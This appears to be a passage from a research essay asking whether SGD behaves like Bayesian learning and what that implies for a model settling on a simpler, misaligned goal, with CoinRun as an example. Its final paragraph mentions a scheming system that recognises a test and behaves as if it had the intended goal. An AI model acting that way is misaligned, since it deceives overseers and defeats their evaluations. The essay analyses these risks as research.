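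### A simpler goal that fits slightly worse

The posterior might also put more probability on an unintended goal when the intended goal fits the data best. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the free-energy formula to compare a region of parameter space containing a simple but misaligned solution with one containing a complex, aligned solution that has a lower loss. The posterior puts more probability on the simpler region, which has the lower learning coefficient λ, until there are enough examples.

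Suppose the misaligned solution's coefficient is lower by 10 and its average loss is higher by 0.01. The posterior then puts more weight on that solution up to about 9,100 examples. If the examples on which it has higher loss are a hundred times rarer, the difference in average loss is only 0.0001, and the posterior puts more weight on it up to about 1.4 million examples. If it has no higher loss on any example, its advantage keeps growing as examples are added.

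A Bayesian learner with a perfectly specified objective could still prefer a simplified version of it for a long time. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect this to be a problem for human values, which involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, because a shortcut that handles most training cases could be much simpler. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the learning coefficients of an aligned and a misaligned system, so we can't yet use the formula to predict when a real system would switch from the simplified objective to the specified one.

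Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD need not find the parameters that the posterior favours. As evidence that the two behave similarly, they cite experiments by Carroll and colleagues with Transformers that learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in their input. SGD first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ and later moved to a memorising one with a higher estimate. This resembles the way a posterior shifts from lower to higher λ as the number of examples grows, except that the shift in the experiments happened as the number of training steps grew.

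The autoencoders that Chen and colleagues trained are a reason not to rely on this resemblance, because the posterior made one switch that SGD never made. If the same happened with goals, a system could keep a simplified goal long after it had seen enough data, according to the formula, to replace it.

### "Provably Bayesian"

Some people treat the link between SGD and Bayesian learning as settled. In an online discussion of how text about AI affects language models, one commenter wrote that SGD provably approximates Bayesian learning. On this view, a model's probabilities for different characters tend towards their frequencies in the training text, so adding more well-behaved AI characters to the text makes the model more likely to act like them.

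The existing proofs don't cover language models. They apply to linear regression and infinitely wide networks under special conditions, and to Langevin dynamics with the right noise and enough time. A language model is a finite network whose features change during training, and engineers usually train it with variants of Adam for a limited time.

The theorems also require data from one distribution, which language models don't have, because engineers train them first on general text and then on examples of how an assistant should behave. The identifiability premise can fail too, because a story about a trustworthy AI may read exactly like one about an AI that hasn't yet betrayed anyone.

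The commenter also thought that a short final stage of training changes a model less deeply than similar material spread throughout training. A Bayesian learner could show the same effect if the cause is that the final stage contains less data. But a posterior that ignores the order of the examples could not reproduce an effect caused by the timing itself.

Part of the commenter's conclusion does not depend on the Bayesian claim. Cross-entropy is lowest when a model's predictions match the frequencies in its training text. Any method that achieves a low enough loss will therefore make the model imitate the mix of characters in that text, at least when it continues similar text. How the model behaves in situations unlike any in the text is a separate question.

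Another participant was more careful, arguing from the fact that the odds between two hypotheses stay fixed when both fit the data equally well, but adding that the conclusions fail to the extent that training isn't Bayesian.

### Which arguments need a Bayesian SGD

Two designers could train agents on the original CoinRun levels with different goals in mind. One wants an agent that seeks the coin, and the other wants one that seeks the end of the level. Because the coin is always at the end, both give the same rewards. If they also use the same network and training method, they are equally likely to get any given agent, whether the method is SGD, guess and check or anything else. If the agents still run to the end when the coin is moved, only the second designer has the agent they wanted, and that is by luck.

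Data that don't distinguish two goals contain no information about which one the designer wanted, whatever the training method. More of these data might still make SGD favour one goal, as label noise can favour one set of weights among many that fit equally well. But the effect would be the same whichever goal the designer wanted, so the designer couldn't count on it to produce the intended one. With any method, the remedy is to supply examples that separate the goals or to change the training procedure so that it favours the intended one.

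Specific numerical estimates are justified only if SGD samples from the Bayesian posterior, or if measurements at least show that it comes close enough. This applies to the 32 to one odds from counting programs, the 10¹⁵ to one odds from a 50-bit difference, and the 1.4 million examples at which a posterior would change its preference. When the task was copying binary numbers, nearly every posterior draw succeeded but only half of the gradient descent runs did, which shows how far off such estimates can be.

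Researchers could measure the odds of each goal directly by training many agents and counting how many pursue it. This is easy in CoinRun, because moving the coin reveals which goal an agent pursues. It would be much harder with systems that might scheme, since a schemer that recognised the test would behave like a system with the intended goal.
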